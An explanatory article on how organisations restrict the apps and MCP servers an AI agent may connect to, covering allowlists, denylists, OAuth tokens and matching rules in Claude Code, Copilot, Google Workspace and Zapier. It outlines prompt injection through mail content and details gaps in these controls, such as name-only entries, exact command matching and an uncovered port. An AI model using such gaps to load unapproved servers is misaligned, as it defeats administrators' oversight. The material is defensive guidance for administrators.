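# Allowlist, blocklist and open modes for the apps an AI agent may connect to

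## What happens when an AI agent is connected to an app?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services as well as writing text. Most of those tools belong to third parties. Before an agent can answer mail, file a bug report or find a contract, someone has to link it to the mail service, issue tracker or document store. Such a third-party service or program is generally called an app, though vendors also use the terms connector, integration and plugin. The link is called a connection, and the agent can keep reading from the app or acting in it until someone removes the connection.

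The agent usually has the same permissions as the user. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude, the company's assistant, inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so it cannot open a Google Drive file that the person cannot open. Most people can open far more than any one task requires, so a connected agent may also have access to far more than it needs.

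Organisations set rules on which apps an AI agent may connect to. In open mode, the agent may connect to any app. In blocklist mode, it may connect to any app except those on a list, and in allowlist mode, it may connect only to the apps on a list. These rules determine whether a connection is allowed, which is one step in the process of connecting an agent to an app.

### The Model Context Protocol

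Many connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The project's home page compares it to a USB-C port, since one type of plug fits many devices. Anthropic introduced the standard in November 2024. By July 2026, Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

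An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two parts, the host and the client. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client runs inside the host and carries messages to and from the servers. A tool is a single operation, such as "search files" or "send message". The model picks a tool and fills in the details, the client passes the call to the server, and the server sends back the result for the model to read.

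Where the server runs makes a large difference. A local server runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it like any other program, and it suits work with files or a database on that computer. It runs with the same privileges as the client, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it may have direct access to the user's system. Approving one is more like approving a software installation than approving a website. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the internet. Anthropic notes that most of Claude's connectors are remote services that the user signs in to.

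### From approval to the first request

Suppose an employee wants ChatGPT to search her work files in Google Drive. Her company's administrator first has to make the app available in the company's ChatGPT workspace, and can limit it to certain groups of staff. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that each user must still sign in to the outside service and consent, so the administrator's step alone doesn't give ChatGPT access to anyone's files.

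The sign-in follows OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on her account at another without sharing her password. ChatGPT sends the employee's browser to the account provider, the service that holds her account and data, which here is Google. She signs in on Google's page, which lists the permissions ChatGPT is requesting, called scopes, such as reading files or sending mail. If she agrees, Google issues OpenAI a token, a credential that works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone revokes it.

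With a remote MCP server the exchange has a few more moves. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets them out:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, the system that signs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client opens the user's browser there, and the user signs in and approves.
3. The browser returns with a temporary code. The client trades the code for a token, and has to produce a one-time secret that it generated before the browser opened. Someone who intercepts the code alone cannot redeem it.
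4. The client attaches the token to every later request. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token for that server and no other.

A client can request more scopes after it first connects. A server that needs only to read files should name a scope such as "files:read" in its first refusal. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server can refuse again and name "files:write", and the client then requests a new token with both scopes. But if the first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The protocol's security guide justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client lacks the information about each service to choose scopes, so the user should choose on the consent screen. In practice, the access a token grants then depends on how carefully the server's developer drew up the list and whether the user reads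 the screen.

All of this applies only when a server requires sign-in, which the protocol makes optional. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers on the open internet, and 40.55 percent of them offered their tools to anyone without sign-in. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could have retrieved more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Most local servers also skip the browser sign-in, because the specification has them take credentials from the computer they run on.

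OpenAI then has to store the credentials for the connection, usually an access token and a refresh token. The access token goes out with each request and lasts a short time, while the refresh token lasts longer and is used to get new access tokens without involving the user. OpenAI encrypts the refresh token in storage, creates access tokens as needed and discards them almost immediately after use. It also keeps both tokens out of the text the model reads, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing them. However, anyone who can steer the agent can still make it use the connection without seeing either token.

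When the employee asks for last year's supplier contract, the model chooses the app's search tool and writes a query. OpenAI's software adds the token, and Google checks it along with the employee's own rights to the file. Google then sends back the matching content, which the model uses in its answer. The connection lasts until the employee removes it, an administrator switches the app off, or the company deletes her account. OpenAI lists events like these as typical triggers for revoking and deleting tokens.

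Some connections skip the personal sign-in. Anthropic has a beta feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, and staff get access when they first log in. A custom connector (one that a customer adds by its web address, outside the vendor's directory) can also run on a single shared credential. It can then reach everything that credential can, including records the user could not open herself.

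### Who holds the token

In the Google Drive example, the agent's vendor, OpenAI, holds the token for the user's account. When the agent connects through a third party's MCP server, there is a second token. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the user first authorises the agent to use an MCP server for Notion, the note-taking service. The server then obtains its own token from Notion so that it can call Notion on the user's behalf. Of the 119 servers that the researchers could test from end to end, 81 worked this way.

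Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids a server from passing the client's token on to the service behind it. The server must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. This stops a token meant for one service from opening another. It also means that whoever operates the MCP server holds the credential for the user's account. That changes little if the operator is Notion itself, but a small developer whom the user found last week would now have standing access to the account. The vendor's encryption protects only the token that the client uses to reach the MCP server.

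Disconnecting an app also gets harder when the token is on another company's machine. Anthropic lets users revoke Claude's access at any time in its settings, but it doesn't control that token. The user may also have to revoke it at the account provider, where it is likely to appear under the server operator's name.

### Four ways a connection can do harm

Every tool call sends data to the app. OpenAI states that an app receives only what is in the specific request and has no general access to the user's stored memories. But the model writes that request, and even a search query about a pending lawsuit can be confidential. Once the data arrives, the app's own terms apply. Anthropic does not run the servers of third-party connectors or control how they handle data, and OpenAI advises customers to treat anything they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally. The server's operator may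 be careless with the data, or may have built the server to collect it.

Connected apps also send text to the agent. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of an email as the same kind of input, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The app need not be malicious. An honest mail service delivers whatever strangers send, so reviewing the mail company doesn't establish whether the next message is safe. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes testing, monitoring and layered safeguards against such attacks, but states that they do not eliminate the risk.

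An agent can also cause damage by mistake. When told to clear out old drafts, it may delete the wrong folder, and OpenAI's whitepaper lists data loss from model errors among the risks of custom apps that can write. The account provider has no reason to refuse the deletion, because the token is valid and the user could have deleted the folder herself. An attacker can cause the same kind of damage deliberately with hostile text, and the text and the resulting action can involve different apps. For example, a message that arrives through the mail app may lead the agent to share a document through the storage app, even though both apps are working as their makers intended.

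Someone who steals a token from the company that stores it can send requests directly to the account, without going through the agent. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, these requests look legitimate to the service that receives them. Short-lived tokens limit the damage. Broad scopes increase it, since a token that can read and delete everything is far more useful to a thief than one that can only read a single calendar.

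Operators of MCP servers appear to guard the sign-in badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each and 325 in all, many of which could lead to leaked data or a hijacked account. The sample was not random, because the team started from 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept only those that let new clients register automatically and could be tested in full. The rate may be lower elsewhere, for instance on servers behind the strict company access controls that shut the researchers out. The team also did not carry attacks through to real users' data. Even so, an administrator who lets staff connect servers of this kind should not assume that the sign-in is secure.

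### Five separate decisions

Allowing an app usually involves five decisions, which different people may make in different places. The table shows what those decisions might be for a mail app.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which apps may connect | Administrator of the agent's workspace | The mail app is on the allowlist |
| Who may use them | The same administrator | The sales team only |
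| Which scopes the token carries | The user or the account provider's administrator, at consent | Read mail and send mail |
| Which actions the agent may take | Administrator of the agent's workspace | Reading on, sending off |
| When the agent must ask first | Administrator or user | Before opening any message |

Open, blocklist and allowlist modes govern the first row and leave the other four alone.

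The third and fourth rows cause the most trouble. OpenAI treats scopes and action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope at the account provider does not turn on the matching action in ChatGPT, and changing the policy on future actions does not withdraw consent the provider has already recorded. In the example, the agent cannot send mail, but the token still permits it. A thief who copied the token could use it outside ChatGPT, where ChatGPT's settings do not apply. Preventing this requires narrowing the scope or revoking the token at the account provider.

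Some actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint require an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, to consent on behalf of the whole organisation. The administrator must accept or cancel the whole request, which may cover several apps, and can't choose individual permissions on the Entra screen. Any permissions the organisation doesn't want to grant therefore have to be removed beforehand in ChatGPT's settings.

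Vendors use inconsistent terms for these decisions. In OpenAI's settings, "Permissions" means the fifth decision, when ChatGPT has to ask before it uses an app. The options range from asking before every read to, for some individual apps, not asking at all. On a consent screen, the same word generally means scopes. Anthropic combines two decisions in one control, where "Blocked" switches an action off, and "Always allow" and "Needs approval" determine whether Claude asks first. OpenAI uses "plugin" to mean a bundle that can hold several apps along with written instructions for the model. An employee can have a plugin installed and still be unable to use the app inside it, so a list of installed plugins doesn't reliably show which apps the agent can reach.

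## How do the three modes decide which apps may connect?

Each mode is a rule that gives a yes or a no for any app. With x for the app, A for the allowlist and B for the blocklist, the rules are:

- Open mode permits every x.
- Blocklist mode permits x unless x is in B.
- Allowlist mode permits x only if x is in A.

An empty blocklist permits every app, just as open mode does, while an empty allowlist permits none. If the set of apps never changed, the two kinds of list could give identical results. For example, if only ten apps existed and a company wanted to permit four of them, it could allow those four or block the other six, and its staff would see no difference.

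The difference appears when someone publishes an eleventh app. It is on neither list, so it may connect under the blocklist but not under the allowlist. In practice, most apps are on neither list, because few administrators will have an opinion on more than a handful of the thousands of MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found.

### Apps that nobody has ruled on

An app is unlisted if the organisation has made no decision about it. Suppose a company has approved its mail app and blocked a note-taking app that it caught copying customer data. Two more apps came out this week, a useful translation tool and a malicious program posing as a calendar, and nobody at the company has looked at either.

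| App | Open mode | Blocklist mode | Allowlist mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail app (approved) | Connects | Connects | Connects |
| Note-taking app (known to be bad) | Connects: mistake | Refused | Refused |
| Translation tool (new, useful) | Connects | Connects | Refused: mistake |
| Fake calendar (new, malicious) | Connects: mistake | Connects: mistake | Refused |

Because the company hasn't heard of either new app, blocklist mode wrongly admits the fake calendar and allowlist mode wrongly refuses the translation tool. Neither mode can give the right result for both apps without information about them. The results in the table also depend on the company having judged the mail app correctly. If the mail app turned malicious next month, it would keep its access in all three modes until someone changed the list.

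Google Workspace, a suite of mail and document services for organisations, has a separate setting for unlisted apps. The setting covers third-party apps that users sign in to with their Google accounts, which can include an AI agent. An administrator can mark each app as trusted, limited to certain data, or blocked, and Google calls the rest "unconfigured apps". The default setting works as a blocklist, because users may sign in to any unconfigured app, and the app can request data from every service that the administrator hasn't restricted. The strictest option refuses all unconfigured apps, so it works as an allowlist.

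Google also has an option in between, which allows an unconfigured app only if it requests nothing beyond the user's name, email address and profile picture. That is enough for a website that just needs a login. An agent that reads mail needs more access, so this option effectively blocks most agents.

Zapier, which links apps into automated workflows and also offers agents, has offered an allowlist mode called "allowed apps" and a blocklist mode called "restricted apps". An account can use only one at a time. When an account switches from restricted to allowed apps, its existing workflows stay on, but Zapier holds any step that uses an app missing from the allowed list. If the account switches back, those apps can run again unless they are on the restricted list. Zapier is now replacing the choice of mode with a single page where administrators sort apps into levels of control and set a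 default for apps they haven't reviewed.

An allowlist also doesn't show why an app is missing from it. The security team may have rejected the app last year, or nobody may have examined it. Zapier tells administrators that leaving an app off the list "is a decision too" and advises them to log the apps they have put off so that they can come back to them.

### Apps on more than one list

Many products let an administrator keep an allowlist and a blocklist at the same time. An app can then match both, so the product needs a rule for which list takes precedence.

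In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the blocklist wins. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, which calls the blocklist a denylist, gives the order of the checks:

1. Claude Code merges the entries from every level of settings, such as the company's and the user's, into one allowlist and one denylist.
2. It blocks any server that matches the denylist, and nothing overrides this.
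3. If an allowlist exists, it blocks every remaining server that doesn't match an entry there.

When an allowlist and a blocklist are combined, a server may connect only if it is on the allowlist and not on the blocklist. In one of Anthropic's examples, a company allows every server under example.com but denies staging.example.com. The staging server matches both lists, so it stays blocked. A server at mcp.example.com loads, but one at other.com does not because it isn't on the allowlist. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes the same rule for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, where a denied server stays blocked even if it also matches the allowlist.

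When both lists are in force, the denylist is mainly useful for making exceptions to broad allowlist entries. Denying a server that no allowlist entry covers has no immediate effect, since Claude Code would refuse it anyway, but it keeps the server blocked if an administrator later adds an allowlist entry that is broader than intended.

Anthropic doesn't apply the third check to built-in servers such as Claude in Chrome or to most servers that the organisation distributes, but the denylist still applies to them. Servers that the host application registers inside its own session skip all three checks.

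Claude Code merges users' denylist entries with the company's, so a user can block a company-provided server for herself without weakening the company's policy. Merging allowlist entries, however, lets more servers connect. By default, a user can extend the allowlist from her own settings file, and Anthropic calls this a "soft allowlist". To make its allowlist final, a company has to turn on a separate setting. Claude Code then ignores everyone else's allowlist entries but still merges the denylists.

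Copilot combines policies more strictly than Claude Code. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), a server must pass the policy of every layer that sets one. If one layer allows a wiki and a calendar, and another allows the wiki and a mail service, only the wiki runs. Claude Code would merge the two lists and allow all three.

Google Workspace Marketplace is Google's store of apps that work with Workspace. Google's *Manage the Marketplace app allowlist for your organization* states that a group's allowlist takes precedence over an organisational unit's "excludelist", which Google formerly called a blocklist. An organisational unit is often a department, while a group can include people from several departments. If an administrator excludes the finance department from an e-signature app but allows the app for a group of contract managers, a finance employee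 in that group can install it.

This makes it easy to grant exceptions to a few people without moving them to another department. It also means that an auditor has to check group memberships as well as the finance department's excludelist to find out who in finance can't use the app.

The name "excludelist" can also mislead because the list only removes apps from an allowlist. According to Google's *Set whether users can install Marketplace apps*, administrators can let users install any app, only allowlisted apps, or no apps. The excludelist has no effect on users who may install any app, so adding a dangerous app to it doesn't block that app for them. Excluding an app for one department works only if the administrator has also allowed it for a larger unit that includes the department.

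To keep that app away from the company's Google data, the administrator has to block it in Workspace's API controls, which hold the settings for unconfigured apps described above. A block there overrides the Marketplace allowlist, even where a group's permission overrides a department's exclusion.

Zapier avoids much of this by using one list at a time and attaching exceptions to it. A company that wants only its accountants to use QuickBooks, the bookkeeping service, puts QuickBooks on the allowed list with an exception that limits it to the accounting team.

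### Empty lists and missing lists

Under the formal rule, an empty allowlist refuses every app. Software often distinguishes an empty allowlist from one the administrator never created. In Claude Code, leaving the allowlist unset allows every server that passes the denylist, while setting it to an empty list blocks every server except those exempt from the allowlist check. An empty denylist and a missing one both block nothing.

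Other products treat an empty allowlist as though it were missing. Cline's *MCP Server Controls* describes a setting in its coding agent called "allowedMCPServers", which differs from Claude Code's "allowedMcpServers" only in capitalization. Cline's list covers MCP servers on the user's own computer, and an empty list imposes no restriction. An administrator who copied an empty list from Claude Code to Cline, expecting it to block every server, would leave all local servers free to connect. Cline has a separate switch for blocking them all.

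In ChatGPT, an empty list can lift a restriction or block everything the list covers, depending on the setting. Administrators can limit which accounts staff may link to an app, for example to those with a company email address, to keep out personal mailboxes. OpenAI states that an empty domain list admits accounts from all domains. For Google Drive, administrators can list the shared drives ChatGPT may reach, and an explicitly empty list blocks every shared drive. The employee's personal area, My Drive, has its own setting. For Microsoft Teams, clearing the lists of teams removes the restrictions those lists imposed.

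| Allowlist | Effect when it is empty |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in Claude Code | Only exempt servers load |
| Local MCP servers in Cline | Any local server may connect |
| Apps in a Zapier account | Members can't use any app |
| Sources of plugins for Copilot | Users can't install plugins from any source |
| Account domains for an app in ChatGPT | Accounts from any domain may connect |
| Shared drives in ChatGPT | ChatGPT can't reach any shared drive |

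Removing the last entry is the riskiest change. Suppose a company allows a single local server in Cline, learns that an attacker has tampered with it, and deletes it from the list. Because an empty list removes the restriction, that server and every other local server may now connect. In Claude Code, the same deletion would have blocked the server. Since the settings pages look so similar, testing is the safest course. OpenAI advises administrators to have a member request one permitted and one restricted item after each change to the content restrictions.

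### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for refusing anything that hasn't been approved predates the personal computer. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. A system built this way denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions.

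They gave two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think some things through, and refusing access to those things is safer than granting it. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have had access, and people notice quickly. But a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it.

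Typing errors are usually easier to notice on an allowlist than on a blocklist. If an administrator misspells the mail server's address on an allowlist, the mail app won't connect, and staff will probably complain that day. If she misspells a malicious server's address on a blocklist, that server connects and everything appears to work. But an allowlist entry can also be too broad, and that error is as hard to notice as one on a blocklist.

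Staff may also struggle to report a refusal accurately. In Claude Code, when a new policy blocks a server that a user set up earlier, the server disappears from her list without a warning or any sign that policy is the reason. Anthropic therefore recommends telling users which servers a new restriction will block. Otherwise, they may waste time looking for a fault in the server.

The principle also applies when software can't interpret a policy. Copilot blocks a malformed or unverifiable configuration. Claude Code's lists can contain variables whose values depend on the computer. If filling in a variable would change the host an entry points to, Claude Code ignores the entry on the allowlist but still applies it on the denylist.

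Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The comparison also happens to show a limit of the principle, since a door that stayed shut during a fire would be dangerous.

In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci uses this kind of case to object to refusing by default. The argument for refusing by default assumes that "access denied" is a safe state. That holds if the system exists to use information, because a person whose request fails still has whatever she had before. It can fail when software controls physical things. Massacci cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to take control back from anti-stall software that was acting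 on faulty sensor readings. He describes this as a denied request for access, after which the aircraft dived.

Most connections between agents and apps carry information, so the aircraft case is only a loose comparison. But agents also run processes that other people depend on, and stopping one halfway, as Zapier does when it holds a step, can do damage. If a workflow takes a customer's payment through one app and books the delivery through another, and an administrator's new allowlist omits the delivery app, the customer may pay for goods that nobody sends. Refusing a connection that is already in use therefore needs planning, and Zapier advises administrators to add the apps their teams currently use before they switch modes.

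Refusing access also disrupts ordinary office work. GitHub lets a company require Copilot to download a fresh copy of the company's policy each time it starts. In the code editor VS Code, Copilot's features stay blocked until the download succeeds, so a developer without a network connection can't use them. A writer for TechRepublic, a technology news site, reports that people who can't sign in to an app with a work account often use a personal one, which is harder for the company to monitor. He bases this on experience and gives no figures.

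The better default for unlisted apps depends on how many are malicious and on the losses from each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of unlisted apps that are malicious, L the average loss from connecting a malicious one, and V the average value lost by refusing a useful one. Admitting unlisted apps by default is better only if (1 − p)V is greater than pL, which means p must be below V / (V + L). If L is 99 times V, the threshold is 1 percent, and refusal is the better default whenever more than one unlisted app in a hundred is malicious.

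Nobody knows p precisely, and L varies with what the agent can reach. V depends partly on how quickly the organisation reviews refused apps. If an administrator reviews an app within a day, V is only the value of one day's use, and refusing by default makes sense even when malicious apps are very rare. If requests wait for months, V is much larger, and people are more tempted to work around the list.

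## How does the software recognise an app on the list?

An administrator who approves "the Notion app" means a product from a company she trusts. The agent identifies the app only by a few pieces of text, such as a label, a web address or the command that starts a program, which it compares with the entries on the list. It will therefore accept an impostor with matching text, and it will still accept the genuine app after its maker has rewritten or sold it.

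| Identifier | What a match shows | What can change while the entry still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Someone gave the server this label | The entire server |
| Web address | The agent is contacting this domain, if the connection is encrypted | The server's code and tools, and who owns the domain |
| Launch command | The computer will run this command with these arguments | The program that the command opens or downloads |
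| Registry ID | A catalogue of servers contains this ID | The code, with each new version |
| OAuth client ID | The program is using a particular registration at the account provider | The program's code and what its operator does with the data |
| Digest of a file | The file is identical to the one someone reviewed | Anything outside the file, such as an online service it calls |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed this content | Anything the signature doesn't cover |

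Unlike the other identifiers, an OAuth client ID identifies the agent to the app, rather than the app to the agent. Google, for example, assigns one to each program that registers to request access to Google accounts, and uses it to recognise ChatGPT. If an agent reaches Google through a third party's MCP server, Google receives the client ID of that server's operator, so blocking the agent's own ID has no effect. Client IDs also aren't secret, so another program can present the same one. A web service can back up its ID with a password-like secret, but a program on a user's computer has no safe place to keep one.

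A digest is a short string that software computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different digest, so a digest is the strictest identifier in the table. The public MCP Registry, a catalogue of servers, requires a digest for each server that comes as an MCPB file, a downloadable package for local servers. According to Model Context Protocol's registry documentation, the registry doesn't check the digest itself, but clients check it before they install the package. This catches a file that someone swapped after publication, but not a harmful new version from the real publisher, who supplies a correct digest for that one too. A digest also can't identify a remote server, because its code stays on the operator's machine.

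Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot both recognise a remote server by its address, a local server by its launch command, and either kind by its name. Neither accepts digests on its list.

### Why a name proves so little

Anthropic and GitHub both warn that a name entry is not a security control. A user types the name when she adds a server or edits a configuration file. If an allowlist contains only the name "github", she can give that name to any program on her computer and Claude Code will load it. A stranger may also have chosen the name, since downloaded projects can include their own configuration files. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* makes the same point about VS Code, where whoever writes the configuration supplies the name, so the name doesn't verify the server's command, address or publisher.

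Names are unreliable on a denylist too. An administrator can block Claude's Slack connector by entering its display name, "claude.ai Slack", but that name can change, and Claude Code adds a number if two connectors share the name. In either case the entry stops matching and the connector loads, so Anthropic recommends blocking by address.

A name is more reliable when the server's author can't choose it. Windows has its own registry of MCP servers. Microsoft states that it always generates a server's "package family name" itself and ignores any that the server supplies. Each server must also declare its tools in advance, and Windows checks that the declared tools match those the server offers when it runs.

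### How Claude Code checks a server

Claude Code goes through the three steps described earlier (merge the lists, check the denylist, check the allowlist) each time it loads a server and whenever a user reconnects or re-enables one. A company can deliver its settings in several ways, such as from Anthropic's servers or in a file on each computer. If the company has locked the allowlist and more than one of these sources includes an allowlist, Claude Code uses the one from the highest-ranked source.

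On the denylist, a match with the server's address, command or name is enough to block it.

The allowlist check is stricter about which kind of match counts. If the allowlist contains any address entries, a remote server has to match one of them. If it contains any command entries, a local server has to match one of those. A name match counts only when the list has no entries of the kind required for that server.

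This rule can leave remote servers less restricted than the list suggests. Suppose an administrator allows the name "github" and one exact command. Local servers must match the command, so labelling one "github" isn't enough to load it. But the list has no address entries, so any remote server labelled "github" still loads, whatever its address. Adding a single address entry prevents this, because every remote server must then match a listed address.

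### Matching commands

A command entry has to match the server's command and every argument, in the same order. Many local servers start through npx, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. An entry for `npx -y server` doesn't match `npx server` or `npx -y server --flag`.

Exact matching suits an allowlist, but it makes a denylist entry easy to get around. One of GitHub's examples blocks the command `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /`, which gives a file server access to the whole disk. Because Copilot matches commands exactly, the entry doesn't block the same command without `-y`. In the example, an allowlist would still stop that version, but a company using only a denylist would have to list every variant.

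Even when a command exactly matches an entry on the list, what it runs or opens can change. GitHub's sample allowlist includes `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, where "latest" means whatever version the publisher has most recently released. One of Anthropic's examples approves a file server with the argument `.`, which stands for the current folder, so the same approved command opens a different set of files depending on where the user starts it.

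Claude Code also ignores a server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, when it checks the server against the list. An entry for `node server.js` matches that command with any settings, and Anthropic notes that some of them change what Node, the program that runs the JavaScript, loads at startup. To control these settings, a company has to define the server itself in a file it installs on each computer.

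### Matching addresses

An address entry can contain an asterisk as a wildcard. `https://mcp.example.com/*` covers every path on one host, and `https://*.example.com/*` covers every subdomain. Claude Code ignores capitalisation in the host name but not in the path.

A wildcard entry admits every subdomain of a domain, so its safety depends on how the domain's owner assigns them. The risk on a company's own domain is mostly a forgotten test server, but a wildcard for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain admits every customer, including one who has just signed up to run a malicious server.

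A wildcard can also replace the scheme, the part of the address before the colon. `*://mcp.example.com/*` allows unencrypted connections as well as encrypted ones. Without encryption, the agent can't confirm that it has reached that domain, because someone on the same network could answer in the domain's place.

Ports, the numbers that separate different services on the same machine, are easier to get wrong. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. When an entry gives no port, Claude Code matches only the default port if the host name is written in full, but every port if the host name contains a wildcard. Matching only the default port keeps an allowlist strict, but it can let connections through a denylist. Anthropic states that denying `https://staging.example.com/*` doesn't block a server on port 8443 of the same host. To block the host on every port and scheme, the entry has to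 read `*://staging.example.com:*/*`.

### One configuration with three servers

Suppose a company wants its developers to use three servers: GitHub's remote server, an internal wiki, and a local program that produces sales reports. It locks the allowlist and enters:

- the address `https://api.githubcopilot.com/*`, for GitHub
- the address `https://*.internal.example.com/*`, for the wiki and any later internal servers
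- the command `python /usr/local/bin/approved-server.py`, for the sales program

It also denies `https://staging.internal.example.com/*`, where engineers test unfinished work. Under Anthropic's rules, these are the results of various attempts to load a server:

| What a developer tries to load | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/`, labelled "code" | Loads | The address matches, and the label doesn't matter |
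| `https://mcp.example.net/`, labelled "github" | Blocked | No address entry matches |
| `https://wiki.internal.example.com/mcp` | Loads | The subdomain wildcard matches |
| `https://staging.internal.example.com/mcp` | Blocked | The denylist matches |
| `https://staging.internal.example.com:8443/mcp` | Loads | The denylist entry covers only port 443, while the wildcard covers every port |
| `python /usr/local/bin/approved-server.py` | Loads | The command matches |
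| The same command followed by `--verbose` | Blocked | The extra argument breaks the match |

The administrator is unlikely to notice the mistake in the fifth row, because both entries appear to treat the staging server the same way and a test on the usual port would show it blocked. In the sixth row, if the developer's account can overwrite `approved-server.py`, she can replace the whole program and the replacement will still load.

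### Copilot's "Registry only" policy

GitHub's older way of restricting servers relies on registry IDs. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* explains that a company first sets up its own registry and enters the registry's address in its settings. The company then chooses either "Allow all", which is open mode, or "Registry only", which allows only servers from the registry to run. The policy covers remote and local servers. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, a local server's installed ID must exactly match its ID in the registry.

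A registry ID can be good evidence of who published a server. To publish in the public MCP Registry under a name that begins "io.github.alice", someone has to sign in to GitHub as Alice. For a name that begins "com.example", the publisher has to prove control of example.com by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Any member of a GitHub organisation could once publish under the organisation's name, but now only its owners can.

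None of this proof reaches the developer's computer. Copilot compares the ID in the installed configuration with the IDs in the registry, but the developer can edit that configuration to keep an approved ID and change the command listed under it. GitHub acknowledges that editing configuration files bypasses the policy, and says it doesn't yet offer strict enforcement against installing servers from outside the registry. The policy can steer cooperative staff towards approved servers, but it won't stop someone who wants to run another one.

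When someone has Copilot seats from more than one organisation, GitHub applies a single policy to them. A parent enterprise's policy overrides an organisation's, and "Registry only" takes precedence over "Allow all". If two policies are still tied, GitHub uses the most recently uploaded registry. The person then can't use a server that is only in the older registry, even though one of their organisations approved it.

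GitHub no longer recommends this method. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes it as a public preview that GitHub isn't prioritising for development, and calls its matching "less secure" than the newer lists' matching.

### What GitHub's lists of August 2026 added

In August 2026, GitHub released an allowlist and a denylist that a company keeps in a central settings file, which users can't override. Entries can identify a server by its address or command as well as its name. The most useful change is that Copilot now checks the address or command itself, so an unapproved command can no longer get through under an approved ID.

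According to Microsoft, the allowlist has taken precedence over the older "Registry only" setting since VS Code 1.145 for the servers that the editor manages. These servers may run only if they match the allowlist, and they don't need to be in the registry. Developers can still use the registry to find servers. VS Code also checks commands and addresses again after filling in any variables, so a developer can't hide an unapproved address in a variable.

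The same address can be written in many ways, and a denylist that compares raw text would miss most of them. Copilot therefore converts both the entry and the server's address to a standard form before comparing them. In GitHub's example, it decodes `%65vil` to "evil", as a web client would, because `%65` is a code for the letter e. It also converts host names to lowercase, turns international characters into their plain-text equivalent, and removes default port numbers and trailing dots. Copilot doesn't let a wildcard in the host name match text in the path. Otherwise `https://*.example.com/*` could match an address on an attacker's domain that has "example.com" in its path.

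A company can't use the denylist to block Copilot's built-in servers, such as the one for GitHub. Servers that run inside the application's memory have no address or command of their own, so a list entry can identify them only by name.

GitHub uses "fail closed" to mean blocking a malformed or unverifiable configuration. A program that skipped a broken settings file would run with no list and admit every server. GitHub doesn't explain in its announcement whether a single bad entry blocks one server or all of them, so an administrator would do well to try a change on a few computers before sending it to everyone.

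### A proposal for signed approval

HTTPS shows that the agent has reached a certain domain, and OAuth establishes whether the user may use the server there, but neither shows that the organisation has approved that server as a source of tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, May 2026) proposes a signed document that would show this approval. It describes a system that Metere's company, Enclawed, built so that its agent could use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

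Under the proposal, a server publishes a small file at a fixed address on its own domain. The file gives the server's ID, publisher, version and clearance (the highest sensitivity of data the server may handle). It can also list the hosts from which the file is valid. A trusted signer signs all these fields with a private key, so changing any of them afterwards invalidates the signature.

The agent's host application keeps a list of trusted keys, which nobody can change once the application has started in its strict version. Before it uses a server, it checks that:

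1. the file is well formed and describes an MCP server
2. the file has a signature and names the key behind it
3. the key is on the list of trusted keys
4. the key hasn't expired
5. the organisation lets this key vouch for the clearance in the file
6. the signature fits the contents
7. the clearance is high enough for the task
8. the server is at one of the listed hosts, if the file lists any

The strict version refuses the server at the first failure. A more permissive version reports the failure as a warning and lets the application go ahead. Even when a server passes all eight checks, the agent can use only the tools on the host's separate list for that server. For example, the host can let an agent search Gmail and write drafts but not delete messages.

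The software passed all 48 of Metere's automated tests, which included 12 invalid files with one deliberate fault each. It rejected every one at the expected check. Metere also used a language model, Llama 3.2, to generate 14,378 forged files and 27,025 different tool names. The names used tricks such as lookalike letters and added spaces to try to get past the list of permitted tools. The software rejected all the files and names. In a test with Google's live Gmail server, it sent a permitted request and blocked one for a tool that wasn't on the list.

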